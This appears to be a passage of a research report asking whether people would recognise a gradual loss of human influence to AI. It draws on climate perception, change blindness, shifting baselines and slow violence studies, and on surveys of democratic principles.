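Studies of individuals show the effect of experience more clearly. Rüttenauer linked records of floods in England and heatwaves across the United Kingdom to data on 35,678 people from a long-running household survey. He compared the same people before and after, so lasting differences between those who live near rivers and those who don't can't explain the results. After a flood close to home or a recent heatwave, people became more likely to believe that climate change would affect the UK within 30 years. The change was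 largest among right-leaning people and those who had been skeptical.

Their behavior stayed the same. The survey asked about seven everyday habits, such as switching off lights in empty rooms and taking their own bags when shopping. None of these habits would protect a home from flooding, so it isn't very surprising that a flood didn't change them. In this study, experience taught people something about climate change but didn't change the value-action gap. The study doesn't quite show that people attributed the flood to climate change, because the question was about the next 30 years and not about what had caused the flood.

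Fabian Dablander's *Extreme weather shapes climate change perceptions worldwide* (University of Amsterdam, 2025) reports a similar pattern on a much larger scale, using surveys of more than 128,000 people in 142 countries. Within a given country, people who said they had experienced a flood, heatwave or similar hazard in the last five years were more likely than others to see climate change as a very serious threat. This is consistent with the finding about exposed countries, since people can live in a country that has floods without being flooded themselves. But people who worry about the climate may also be more likely to remember a hot week as a hazard, a problem Rüttenauer avoided by using official records.

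Other research disagrees about how often extreme weather changes people's views on climate change. *The effect of different extreme weather events on attitudes toward climate change* (Visconti and Young, 2024) notes that many studies find that it affects concern or policy support, and many others find no effect. *Studying extreme events* (2024), a review, concludes that extreme events often seem to reinforce people's existing opinions. A meta-analysis that Cologna and colleagues cite found that the effect's size varied notably by type of event, which could explain some of the disagreement.

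Timing could explain more of it. In *Come Rain or Shine*, a working paper, concern rose after extreme heat and faded within a few months. If that is typical, a measure of exposure averaged over decades will miss most of the effect, and so will a survey conducted the following spring.

Some research also challenges the finding that behavior doesn't change. Economics Observatory's *How do climate disasters affect pro-environmental behaviour?* says that people respond much more when a disaster hits their own postcode, and *Aligning attitudes and actions* (2026) reports that experience of extreme weather raises both concern and environmentally friendly behavior. Both are consistent with distant disasters having little effect, but neither shows whether the people who respond have identified the cause.

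People don't always have to identify climate change by themselves. After a series of storms flooded parts of England and Wales in the winter of 2013–14, Prime Minister David Cameron and the national media blamed the floods at least partly on climate change (Demski, Capstick and colleagues, 2016, *Experience of extreme weather affects climate change mitigation and adaptation responses*), so people whose homes had flooded could hear about the link on the news.

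Vlasceanu and colleagues tested an intervention that gives people such help. It presented recent disasters in the participant's own country as effects of climate change and asked participants to write about the effects on their community. This raised belief more than any other intervention did, but only by the 2.3 points shown in the table. Average belief was already high, which left little room for it to rise, and the effect was larger among people who had been unsure. The result is causal evidence that drawing the connection for people can help, though the study measured general belief, not whether participants would connect the next flood to climate change.

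### Where AI differs from the climate

Climate scientists have thermometers and long records. They can also estimate how much more likely emissions made a particular heatwave by simulating the climate with and without those emissions and comparing how often such heat occurs. For AI, there is no agreed measure of human influence over institutions and no simulation of the same government without AI. Of the differences between the two cases, this is probably the one that makes a loss of control hardest to recognize. When Cameron linked the floods to climate change, he could rely on projections that had warned of more flooding. An official who said that a city's residents had lost influence to AI would have no comparable projection to cite, and an opponent could claim the opposite with about as much evidence.

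Warming also doesn't make thermometers less reliable. But if AI systems come to write much of the news and many official reports, people will depend on AI for evidence about what AI is doing. This would be a problem even if the evidence were accurate, because people would have fewer independent ways to check it.

Another difficulty is that the immediate benefit of AI can be hard to separate from the harm. Fossil fuels also benefit their users immediately, which is why the driver likes his car, but the drive to work and the flood are separate events, and nobody needs persuading that a flood is bad. In the invented benefits office, the fast, polite letter is the benefit, and it is also where the human check may have gone missing. A resident who gets the right decision in two days has good reason to think that the system is working, and usually she will be right.

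Other differences make a loss of control to AI easier to recognize than climate change. Nobody can trace a flood to a particular car, because carbon dioxide from a billion vehicles mixes in the air. An AI system has a vendor, a contract and a date when the office switched it on. If the office has to disclose these, a claimant can at least find out whether AI had any part in the decision to refuse her claim. An auditor can also have people decide a sample of cases again. Climate scientists can only simulate a world without emissions, but an office can work without AI for a month and compare the results.

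Party politics may also hinder recognition less with AI than with climate change. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 171 studies in 56 nations in which political ideology was the strongest demographic correlate of belief in climate change. Large and nearly equal majorities of both parties saw AI as a possible threat to humanity in the 2023 YouGov survey. So neither party has yet made doubt about AI's dangers part of its identity, and both might consider an accurate report that AI had caused some change. This could easily shift once the parties disagree about what to do, and Democratic voters already rate AI as more important to their vote than Republican voters do.

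Once people had recognized a problem with AI, they would also find it easier to act on than climate change, because they could benefit without waiting for others to act. A city that restores proper checks in its benefits office gets fewer wrong decisions whatever other cities do, whereas cutting its emissions would barely change its weather. That weakens the driver's excuse, at least for public offices. Companies and countries that compete with rivals have more reason to hesitate.

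The advantages on AI's side mostly apply to one system in one place. A general decline in human influence would involve thousands of offices, companies and newsrooms, and even if each were audited, the results would be hard to combine. A benefits office might report its rate of missed errors, a newsroom the share of stories that no person had edited, and a company how many decisions its managers approved unread. These measures share no common unit, whereas climatologists can combine readings from thousands of weather stations because every station records temperature in degrees.

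## Can people see a change that happens slowly?

Nothing measures human influence over institutions the way a thermometer measures temperature, so people would have to notice much of its loss themselves. They may miss a change as it happens, or see every step and find each one acceptable. Someone who arrives after the change may not know that things were ever different. Most research on these failures is about things much simpler than a government, such as photographs, colored dots and the weather.

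### Watching for the change

Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, showed people photographs in which one thing changed over 12 seconds. In one experiment, an object such as a chimney on a house faded in or out. In another, an object changed color. Participants knew that something would change, searched for it, and clicked where they thought it had happened. Other participants saw the first and last pictures with a quarter-second blank screen in between, or saw one replace the other instantly. Another group saw a single picture and guessed what the researchers might change. The table gives the share of changes that each group located.

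| What changed | Instant swap | Gradual change | Swap with a blank screen | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object appeared or disappeared | 97% | 64% | 57% | 16% |
| Object changed color | 92% | 31% | 41% | 20% |

The instant swaps show that the changes were large enough to see. A slow fade apparently doesn't attract attention the way an abrupt change does. Participants who were looking at the right spot could see the fade, so the problem was attention rather than eyesight. Larger changes weren't noticeably easier to find than smaller ones.

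Some of the correct clicks were probably lucky. If participants guessed as well as the guessing group when they missed a color change, they saw only about 14 percent of the gradual color changes, and lucky guesses account for the rest of the 31 percent. The groups were also small, with 9 to 13 people in each. *A novel semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* acknowledges that people can miss large changes that happen slowly, but says there is little research on them.

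The participants had a better warning than worried citizens get. The researchers told them that the picture in front of them was changing and what kind of change to look for, but the participants still missed many of the changes.

People were somewhat better at detecting color changes with the blank screen than when the change happened in full view. Simons and colleagues speculate that people who expected a blank knew they would have to remember the first picture, while people watching a slow change assumed it would catch their attention. Partway through a pilot study, one participant began on her own to study the picture at the start, close her eyes until the end, and compare. The experiment with objects doesn't support the idea, since the blank screen gave no advantage there, but half-faded objects look odd, which may have made the gradual changes easier to notice.

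### Small steps and a failed replication

A person who notices every step may still accept each one because it is only slightly worse than the last. Gino and Bazerman reported this in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009), but one of them no longer believes the finding.

In their first study, 76 participants, mostly students, played a role like an auditor's. They saw photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of how much money the jar held, and could approve the estimate by signing a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10 percent. The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates were honest for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, they climbed by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 at the same point. Both groups then saw the same inflated estimates for six rounds. Those who had seen the gradual climb approved 52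 percent of them, and those who had seen the jump approved 24 percent.

Max Bazerman later took part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, which did not confirm the result. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators report the sources of data in their joint papers, that he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had access to the raw data. According to The Atlantic, a Harvard Business School investigation concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four papers. She denies any wrongdoing. Whether or not she committed misconduct, the failed replication is reason enough to set this result aside.

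Even a solid result from the first study would not have shown that people failed to notice, because participants could make money by approving estimates they knew were false. They earned 4 percent of every estimate they approved and faced a one-in-ten chance of a check, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was too far off. For a false estimate of $14, the payment was 56 cents and the expected penalty was 50 cents, leaving an average gain of 6 cents. Gino and Bazerman designed a later study to separate the effect of the payment from a failure to notice, but Bazerman has no raw data for that one either.

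A failed replication also doesn't prove that people catch misconduct that grows in small steps. It is still unknown whether an official like the one in the invented benefits office would become more lenient step by step.

### Baselines that move

In a 1995 essay, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured losses from there. More generally, a *shifting baseline* is a drift in what people consider normal as conditions change.

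This can happen without anyone misjudging anything. Suppose a fish stock shrinks by 2 percent a year. Over a 30-year career, a scientist sees it fall by 45 percent, which she would almost certainly notice. The next two scientists each start from a smaller stock and see it fall by another 45 percent. After 90 years, 84 percent of the fish are gone, but no scientist has seen the stock fall by more than 45 percent.

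Fishers' memories fit this account. Old fishers recalled catching up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day ever as young fishers did on theirs, and few young fishers realized that large species had once been common. Old fishers have had more chances at a big catch and may exaggerate, but that probably doesn't fully explain a difference as large as 25 times.

With AI, ordinary staff turnover could have the same effect. A clerk who joins an office after it starts using AI has never seen her colleagues decide a case without it. She may think the job has always been to approve drafts.

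A baseline can also shift within one person's memory, faster than generations replace each other. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, estimated how fast this happens with the weather. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts that 12.8 million users in the continental United States wrote between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted the posts about weather in each county each week. They defined a week's temperature as unusual if it differed from that county's 1981–1990 average for the time of year. They then compared how much people posted about unusual temperatures in counties that had already had several years of similar departures and in counties that hadn't, adjusting for rain, humidity, cloud, season and the number of Twitter users.

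People posted more about the weather during unusually cold weeks in cold conditions and unusually hot weeks in hot, humid conditions. But after about five years of the same unusual cold, they no longer posted more about it. The extra posts about heat faded even sooner, though that estimate is less precise. The pattern fits people judging the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, with the most weight on two to four years earlier.

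When the baseline follows the climate this closely, people can miss a very large change. Suppose the temperature rises by 0.05°C a year and people compare each year with the weather of four years before. After fifty years the temperature has risen by 2.5°C, but they still perceive a difference of only 0.2°C. Moore and colleagues ran a more realistic version of this calculation, using climate projections for a century of high emissions. Temperatures stayed only slightly above the moving baseline, and about a quarter of years were cooler than people would have expected.

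By the same arithmetic, a fast change would be easier to see. If an office handed most of its decisions to AI within three years, people who compared it with the office of four years earlier would see nearly the whole change. Gradual disempowerment would be hardest to see if it took decades, with each year much like the one before.

Moore and colleagues tested whether people had stopped posting about extreme temperatures because they no longer minded them. They measured how positive or negative people's language was in posts that didn't mention the weather. It was more negative in weeks of extreme cold or humid heat, even after five to ten years of exposure. People seem to have stopped remarking on the weather while it still bothered them.

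Moore and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, after the story of a frog that stays in slowly heated water until it dies. In reality, a healthy frog tries to get out once the water becomes uncomfortable, and the researchers call the metaphor apocryphal. The metaphor also fits their result poorly, because the frog in the story doesn't feel that anything is wrong, whereas the Twitter users' moods kept suffering.

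The number of posts is an indirect measure of what people notice. Someone may know that winters were colder in their childhood but not post about it because their friends know it too. The study also covers only average temperatures. Moore and colleagues think that people may get less used to storms, floods and wildfires than to changes in average temperature, which would help explain why a nearby flood could still change what people in England believed about the climate.

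### The lake that stopped freezing

In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues tested whether presenting the same slow warming differently would make it seem more important. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in July 2025 as *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*.

In the first experiment, 799 people read about an invented town with cold winters and a lake where people skated. Some then saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. Others saw a graph showing whether the lake had frozen over each year. The researchers paired the graphs so that the trend was equally strong in both kinds. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for people who saw the temperature graph. The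 lake group also gave a higher rating for how much the temperature had changed, though they hadn't seen any temperatures.

The difference remained when the researchers drew a trend line through the temperatures, so people hadn't simply failed to spot the upward trend. The difference also appeared in an experiment with real lake and temperature records.

A second experiment, with 398 people, suggests a reason. Participants said whether their graph had a point where the data departed sharply from the usual pattern. Among those who saw the lake record, 73 percent said it did, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures. Neither kind of graph had such a point, because the researchers had generated both with a constant rate of change. Participants who thought they saw one also rated the impact of climate change higher.

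Liu and colleagues explain the illusion with a statistical model that looks for a break in a series. For each year *i*, it calculates

P(break at *i*, given the data) ∝ P(the data, given a break at *i*) × P(break at *i*)

The model starts by giving every year the same probability of being the break. A year then gets a high probability if one pattern fits the data before it well and a different pattern fits the data after it. For temperatures, a pattern is an average plus some scatter around it. Winters vary a good deal, so a slow rise can pass for scatter. In a yes/no record, such as whether a lake froze, a change is harder to mistake for scatter. If the lake freezes with probability *p* each winter, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the scatter depends entirely on *p*. When frozen winters become scarce, the model must attribute this to a change in *p*. In 30 simulated pairs of series, the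 model concentrated its probability on fewer years for the lake records than for the temperatures.

This shows that even a sensible method can mistake a slow change for a sudden break if it looks only for breaks. The model cannot represent a slow drift. People may make the same mistake for the same reason, but the match between their answers and the model's doesn't establish that. Liu and colleagues also mention simpler explanations, such as a yes/no record being easier to read.

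A higher rating isn't necessarily more accurate, since there was no correct rating for the town and the sudden break was an illusion. The questions also named climate change, so the experiments don't test whether people would have identified the cause themselves.

A city could still borrow the idea by reporting each year whether a resident could reach a person with the power to change an AI system's decision. The year in which the answer became "no" would stand out. But unlike the freezing point of water, most cutoffs for human control have to be chosen by someone, and that choice determines when the alarming change seems to happen. In the benefits office, a yes/no record of whether officials overruled at least one draft in twenty would look equally alarming if they overruled fewer because the drafts had improved.

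### When people widen a category

Exposure doesn't always dull judgment. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies. In the first, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some of the students. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

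The researchers found the same pattern with threatening faces and research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. In further studies with dots, the effect persisted even when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer or paid them to judge consistently.

By analogy, if serious losses of control over AI became rarer, people might start using "loss of control" for milder cases, such as a chatbot that won't transfer a customer to a person. They could then think the problem was as bad as ever even though it was shrinking.

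When researchers made blue dots more frequent in one study, participants became less likely to call a given dot blue. That study is the only relevant evidence on what would happen if losses of control became more common. Applied to AI, it would predict that people stop counting borderline losses of control as losses. An official who signs AI-written refusals without reading them might seem shocking when only one office works that way, but unremarkable once most offices do.

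The result does not imply that people would stop recognizing obvious cases, such as an AI system that nobody can shut down. It is unclear how far it extends beyond dots, since the researchers didn't test an increase with faces or proposals. In every study, the researchers also showed participants each case and asked them to judge it, whereas nobody asks a claimant who receives a letter whether it is an instance of lost control.

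Levari's findings therefore fit shifting baselines better than they first seem to. In both, people compare what they see with what they have seen recently, so they judge a problem more strictly as it becomes rarer and more leniently as it becomes more common.

Other research suggests the opposite. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that people doing a visual search for a target among other items usually miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, because they become more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target. If people recognize losses of control in the same way, they should catch a larger share of them as losses become more common. Which result applies may depend on whether people are actively searching or just judging whatever they encounter.

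### What a society can detect

These experiments measured what individuals notice, but a society can recognize a change if only some of its members notice it and convince the rest. Participants in Simons and colleagues' experiment located a gradual color change 31 percent of the time. If 12 people looked at the same picture and each had that chance independently, at least one would click on the right place about 99 percent of the time. The true figure would be lower because some changes were hard for everybody. But about eight of the 12 would point somewhere else, so the group would need a way to tell who was right. In the laboratory they could look at the first picture again, but elsewhere they need a record from before the change.

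Moore and colleagues relied on such a record. Twitter users' idea of normal weather shifted within a few years, but the researchers could measure the shift because the temperature data from the 1980s stayed the same. Old catch records can give the same kind of fixed baseline to a scientist who never saw the earlier fish stocks. The pilot participant made a similar comparison when she studied the first picture and closed her eyes until the last.

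Journalists can also preserve a record, find people who noticed the change, and publish what they say. But journalists' own sense of what is normal may shift along with everyone else's. News organizations wrote under 5 percent of the posts in the Twitter data, but Moore and colleagues point out that editors' decisions about what is newsworthy could have influenced what other people posted. If so, those decisions contributed to the fading interest in unusual weather.

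Good statistics don't guarantee that people will notice a change, either. Moore and colleagues cite political scientists who argue that policy tends to advance when the public focuses on a problem, and that experts can achieve little without that attention. A statistical office might document a decline in human influence over thirty years while most people compared each year with a few years before and saw little difference. A display like the lake record might help the office explain the decline, if it had started collecting the figures early enough.

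Unlike temperature readings, many of the figures that matter for AI would also depend on human judgment. Someone would have to decide, for example, whether an official had really reviewed a case. Participants in Levari and colleagues' experiments couldn't keep their standards fixed even when paid to, and the drift showed up when they judged the same colors early and late. An agency could check for similar drift by setting aside a few hundred decisions this year, with its reviewers' verdicts, and mixing them unmarked into the cases that reviewers assess in 2031. If the new reviewers approved old cases that their predecessors had flagged, the agency would know that its standard had moved, and roughly how far.

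## What does research on slow violence show?

Pollution can make people ill over decades, and the companies responsible save money as long as nobody makes the connection. Researchers often call this kind of harm *slow violence*. In the experiments with photographs and dots, by contrast, nobody got hurt or profited when a participant missed a change. Researchers study slow violence mostly through case histories and interviews, so they can describe what happens to people who live with it, but they can't say how often people miss it.

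### Why slow harm doesn't look like violence

In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, the literary scholar Rob Nixon (2011) defines slow violence as violence that happens gradually and out of sight, with delayed damage spread over time and space. People usually don't regard it as violence because they think of violence as an event. If a factory explosion kills forty people, everyone can say when and why they died. If waste from the same factory gives forty people cancer over thirty years, they die at different times, of a disease that also kills people who never lived near a factory.

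One of Nixon's cases is Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces sprayed over Vietnam to strip the forests of leaves. It contained dioxin, which builds up in the fat of ducks and fish and passes to the people who eat them. Nixon cites a 2002 study that found 135 times as much dioxin in people's blood in Bien Hoa as in Hanoi, far north of the spraying. An American medical committee has linked 17 conditions to the herbicide, and those affected include thousands of children born decades after the war.

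In 2003 a *New York Times* editorial said that the United States had killed or helped kill at least 1.5 million people in Vietnam "during our dozen years there." Rob Nixon objects to that phrase because it limits the count to the years when American troops were there. He writes that hundreds of thousands more survived the war and died later from Agent Orange. That total is hard to check, since people who were never exposed also get many of the same diseases. The editorial writers left out these later deaths without denying them, by dating the war in the usual way.

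Nixon argues that the media, the courts and politicians all deal better with events than with slow harm. A television crew can film a burning building more easily than dioxin in a fish. A court has to decide who caused an illness, but by the time the illness appears, people have often forgotten the cause and nobody has counted the victims. A politician who spends money to prevent the harm gets no credit before the next election, but can get credit for a tax rebate that arrives by August. In the Social Text interview *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), Nixon describes the result as a long-term emergency that keeps getting worse while people deal with more immediate ones. He adds that those responsible can count on people forgetting. He also quotes a memo that says "Doubt is our product" to show that some of them pay to keep the public unsure.

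A sudden disaster doesn't guarantee attention either. Nixon compares the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's factory in Bhopal, India, with the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant. He argues that Western media followed Chernobyl for much longer because it was close to Western Europe and fitted the Cold War story of a communist threat. Yet some of Chernobyl's harm was slow to appear. Nixon writes that an epidemic of thyroid cancer began four years later, and that iodine pills could have prevented it if they had been handed out during the 18 days Mikhail Gorbachev took to acknowledge the explosion on television. A sudden loss of control over AI could likewise have slow effects that people miss while they watch the dramatic ones.

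Nixon could only write about harms that somebody had eventually recognized. His cases show that recognition can come decades late, but they don't show how often harm goes unrecognized.

### People who live beside the plants

Under Nixon's definition, slow violence happens out of sight. In *Slow violence and toxic geographies* (2019), the geographer Thom Davies asks, "out of sight to whom?" Between 2016 and 2018 he did fieldwork in Freetown, a small Louisiana settlement that former slaves founded in 1872. It lies on an 85-mile stretch of the Mississippi with 136 petrochemical plants and seven oil refineries.

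A woman Davies calls Daisy had lived there for seven decades, on land her family had owned since 1878. Companies had put 118 large storage tanks within two miles of her home. She told him that the grass no longer got as green as it used to, and that the air was sometimes so full of gas that she could hardly breathe. Other residents described trees that gradually died, vegetables that failed to sprout, and birds and frogs that had disappeared. Some showed him cracks that had spread around their doorframes. Davies often couldn't see these changes himself. He argues that the slowness of the harm helped residents see it, because they had years to learn what was normal and watch it change.

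This seems to contradict Moore and colleagues' findings on unusual weather, but they measured people's posts, not their memories. Families in Freetown had also grown their own vegetables. People who have planted the same plot for decades have a rough record of what it used to produce, unlike people who buy their vegetables.

Noticing a change is also easier than identifying its cause. The residents blamed the plants for the cracks and the cancers. Davies didn't set out to test whether they were right, and he describes the health effects as contested. It is harder to find another explanation for the smell of gas than for the cracks, since soft ground beside a river can crack a doorframe just as heavy construction can.

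The residents had trouble getting anyone to act, whether or not they were right about everything. They told Davies that the companies and the state regulator often ignored their complaints. In 2016 a university law clinic objected to a planned methanol plant, arguing that it would disproportionately affect African Americans, who make up about 95 percent of residents of Freetown and nearby settlements. The plant still got its permits. Nixon had called for more arresting stories about slow harm. Davies replies that Freetown had plenty of these stories, but that they weren't treated as important.

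Nixon and Davies disagree less than this suggests. Nixon also discusses who has the authority to be a witness, and says the media are more likely to bury a story when it comes from people whose word carries little weight. Davies's objection applies mainly to Nixon's definition of slow violence, which other writers often quote.

### Conflicting accounts

The residents of another petrochemical district were much less certain. *Flammable* (Auyero and Swistun, 2009) is a study of the shantytown on the edge of Buenos Aires that Débora Swistun comes from. A review in Society and Space describes the shantytown as hemmed in by a petrochemical complex and the foul water of the Río de la Plata. The local government renamed it Flammable after an oil ship exploded in 1984.

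The book draws on two and a half years of fieldwork, according to a synopsis from the bookseller Powell's. Flammable had a hazardous waste incinerator and an unmonitored landfill as well as the polluted river. Its nearly 5,000 residents could hardly have failed to see the pollution, but they doubted or even denied that it was harming them. Auyero and Swistun trace these doubts to officials, companies, doctors and lawyers, who gave residents conflicting accounts of the harm. Swistun (2020), in *In search of environmental justice and possible futures for the Flammable neighborhood*, calls the effect of these accounts a "labor of confusion."

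A sensible person can end up unsure when experts contradict each other. Suppose a mother thinks there is a 50 percent chance that fumes are causing her son's rash. A doctor tells her they are, and she thinks a doctor is three times as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false. Her odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75 percent. Then a company engineer tells her the fumes are harmless. If she trusts him as much as the doctor, her odds return to 1:1. If she knows the company would deny the harm whether or not it was real, she should ignore the engineer and stay at 75 percent. But she may not know that, and the doctor may have an employer to please too.

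Nixon describes doubt that companies pay for, but officials, doctors and engineers who each speak for their own reasons can create much the same confusion without anyone planning it. The residents in Flammable were not just uncertain but also doubted themselves, disagreed with one another and kept waiting for something to happen. One chapter of the book is called "Collective disbelief in joint action."

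A person can fail to see a harm, see it but be unsure what it means, or be sure what it means but be ignored. The same remedy won't work for all three.

| Failure | Example | What the person might say | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not seeing | A reader whose count of the war dead stops with the war | "I haven't noticed anything wrong." | Measurements, and records from before the change |
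| Not being sure | A resident of Flammable | "Something may be wrong, but everyone tells me something different." | A source with no stake in the answer |
| Not being heard | A resident of Freetown | "Something is wrong, and I keep telling them." | An official who has to investigate and reply |

An information campaign might help the newspaper reader, but it would not help Daisy, and people in Flammable might treat it as one more account to weigh against the others.

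All three failures could occur in the invented benefits office. The official who signs the letters misses errors without realizing it. A claimant isn't sure whether the system is accurate, because the vendor says it is and a clerk says it often gets incomes wrong. The clerk may be quite sure, but her manager has read the annual report and thinks the system is a success. We couldn't distinguish these three cases by polling people on how worried they are about AI.

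### An experience without a name

Some people see a harm and feel that something is wrong, but can't make sense of it or can't explain it to others. In *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) calls this *hermeneutical injustice* when the experience is important and their society has no shared concept for it because people like them have had little part in forming its shared concepts.

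Her main example is Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the 1970s. A professor there repeatedly touched her and once forced kisses on her in an elevator. She developed pains in her back and neck, asked for a transfer, didn't get one, and quit. When she applied for unemployment benefits, an investigator asked why she had left. She didn't know how to describe what had happened and said her reasons were personal, and the office refused her claim.

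Wood later told her story to a group of women at the university and learned that they had all had similar experiences. They decided to hold a public meeting and needed a name for its subject. They considered "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion" before settling on "sexual harassment." Felstiner and colleagues call this step naming. Before it, Wood could have confided in a friend, but she had no name for what had happened that an official could write on a form.

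The professor had no concept of sexual harassment either, but this protected him. Fricker regards Wood's situation as unjust because women had little part in the professions, such as law and journalism, that did most to shape shared concepts. Someone with an illness that medicine hasn't yet identified may be just as unable to explain herself, but she is unlucky rather than unjustly treated. What Davies reports from Freetown is closer to what Fricker calls *testimonial injustice*, in which prejudice makes a listener believe a speaker less than she deserves.

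People who lose influence to AI may at first be unlucky in Fricker's sense, because the change is new and nobody has good words for it. It would come closer to an injustice if the companies that sell and use AI supplied most of the words. Clerks in a benefits office might then learn to say "efficiency" when they mean that they can no longer correct a decision. This is conjecture, and the clerks already have ordinary words for the change, since anyone can complain about having to rubber-stamp decisions. The young Americans in the *New York Times* focus groups also described a shift of power from workers to employers without a special term.

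The words people do have can also hide who is responsible. After earthquakes killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey in February 2023, the president described the country's citizens as resigned to God, and officials of his party called the dead martyrs. Yetiş and Bakırlıoğlu (2023) argue in *Fatalistic normalisation, daunted managerialism and afflictive condemnation as forms of slow violence* that this language presented deaths caused by official misconduct as fate. Calling AI an unstoppable force could similarly leave people with no one to hold responsible.

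A name for the gradual loss of influence may still help people less than the term "sexual harassment" did. The women at Cornell had all felt mistreated before they had the term, but a person whose say over her city's decisions has shrunk a little may not have felt that anything was wrong.

### Slow violence and human rights

Teo (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and its ‘slow violence’ to human rights*, applies Nixon's term to AI. Most work on AI and human rights is about whether AI violates a particular right, such as privacy. Teo argues that AI also gradually wears away the ideas that human rights depend on, and that it does so at three levels.

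The first level is the individual. Human rights are supposed to let a person stand up to someone far more powerful. To do that, she must understand what happened to her and be able to hold someone accountable. Teo argues that people are increasingly unable to do either when an AI system harms them. The claimant in the benefits office, for example, can't tell from her letter that an AI system drafted the refusal.

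The second level consists of the reasons for having particular rights, including privacy, freedom of expression and freedom of thought. Teo argues that AI upends the assumptions behind these reasons. For example, one familiar argument for free expression is that people who hear competing views can work out which is better. That argument would be weaker if AI systems wrote most of what people read and selected it separately for each reader, even if everyone remained free to speak.

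The third level is human dignity, which Teo treats as the foundation of all the rights. Teo argues that even broad interpretations of dignity can't deal with the new challenges AI may pose to it. This level is the most speculative, and Teo calls the challenges "putative."

The first level is the closest to Nixon's idea, because people suffer the harm, and it is also the easiest to test. Researchers could follow similar services with and without AI for several years and compare how many people knew who had made a decision about them, how many appealed, and how many wrongly refused people won their appeals. At the other two levels, a set of ideas wears away, so calling the loss violence is a metaphor. That loss would also be especially hard to recognize, because nobody directly experiences the weakening of an argument for free speech, whereas a wrongly refused claimant at least has a letter.

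Teo (2025) warns that AI could lead to "contextual atomisation," which would threaten the social conditions in which people exercise moral judgment. If AI isolates people in this way, it could also keep them from naming what happens to them. Wood and the other women found their word by comparing experiences, but claimants who each deal privately with a chatbot may never meet to do the same.

### Is a loss of influence violence?

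Broad definitions of violence include harm done without physical force. Davies quotes the sociologist Johan Galtung, who wrote in 1969 that violence is present when something influences people so that they end up physically or mentally below their potential. Yetiş and Bakırlıoğlu extend slow violence to insecure work and the decline of the welfare state. Nixon himself includes domestic abuse in which one person withholds food, medical treatment or company from another without hitting them.

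Nixon's idea of "displacement without moving" comes closest to gradual disempowerment. He means that people can stay where they are while losing the land and resources that made the place livable. In the decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people would likewise keep their homes and their votes, but the economy and the state would no longer depend on them.

There are good reasons to use the term more strictly, though. Davies warns that "violence" loses its meaning if it covers everything, and he notes that calling something violent implies brutality and intent. A city council that buys software to speed up its decisions shows neither. Yetiş and Bakırlıoğlu stretch the term furthest by defining slow violence as the process that keeps people from recognizing violence. Like Sahoo's definition of memetic capture, their definition assumes that recognition fails, which a researcher would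 want to test. It also fits Daisy badly, since she saw much of what was happening to her.

If officials at the benefits office get worse at checking drafts and the drafts never improve, the office sends out more wrong decisions every year, and some of them may lead to people losing their homes. "Slow violence" is a reasonable name for this harm because it is gradual, scattered and easy to overlook. The term doesn't help in the mixed case, where the city has also lost control but better drafts mean that fewer people are hurt each year. Someone looking for victims of slow violence might then conclude that all was well.

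Davies's question is useful in either case because it directs researchers to the people nearest the change. For AI, these include the clerks and claimants who deal with the systems every day, and people living near data centers, some of whom have already organized against the centers. Researchers still need a comparison to check what these people report. They learned a great deal from the dioxin levels in Bien Hoa because they could compare them with those in Hanoi. A city where some offices still decide cases without AI allows a similar comparison, but only until the last of those offices switches over.

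## Do people who value democracy recognize its erosion?

In an AP-NORC poll, 8 in 10 adults endorsed the principle that AI should stay under human control. Nearly everyone in a democracy also endorses democratic principles, and political scientists have spent decades studying whether people notice when someone violates them. Democratic erosion is therefore the closest political comparison to losing control of AI.

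*Fundamental Principles of Democracy* (Prothro and Grigg, 1960) reports interviews with registered voters in two university towns, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Between 94.7 and 98.0 percent agreed with general statements such as "Every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy." The interviewers also asked about ten specific cases, and in each one fewer than 90 percent of voters gave the same answer.

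On some specific questions, most voters contradicted a principle that nearly all of them had endorsed. Majorities in both Ann Arbor and Tallahassee said that only taxpayers should vote in a city referendum on a tax-funded project. Highly educated voters gave the most democratic answers overall, but 75.8 percent of them in Ann Arbor and 81.5 percent in Tallahassee agreed. Majorities also said that a legally elected Communist should not be allowed to take office as mayor. In Tallahassee, 42.0 percent said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor.

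These answers don't quite show that people fail to recognize breaches. Prothro and Grigg acknowledge that limiting a referendum to taxpayers might be good policy, and that it contradicts the principle only if the principle has no exceptions. Many voters may have had exceptions in mind that they had no chance to mention when asked about the general statement. People's answers also differed from their conduct. A Black candidate had campaigned for mayor of Tallahassee a few months before the survey, and white residents made no effort to stop him.

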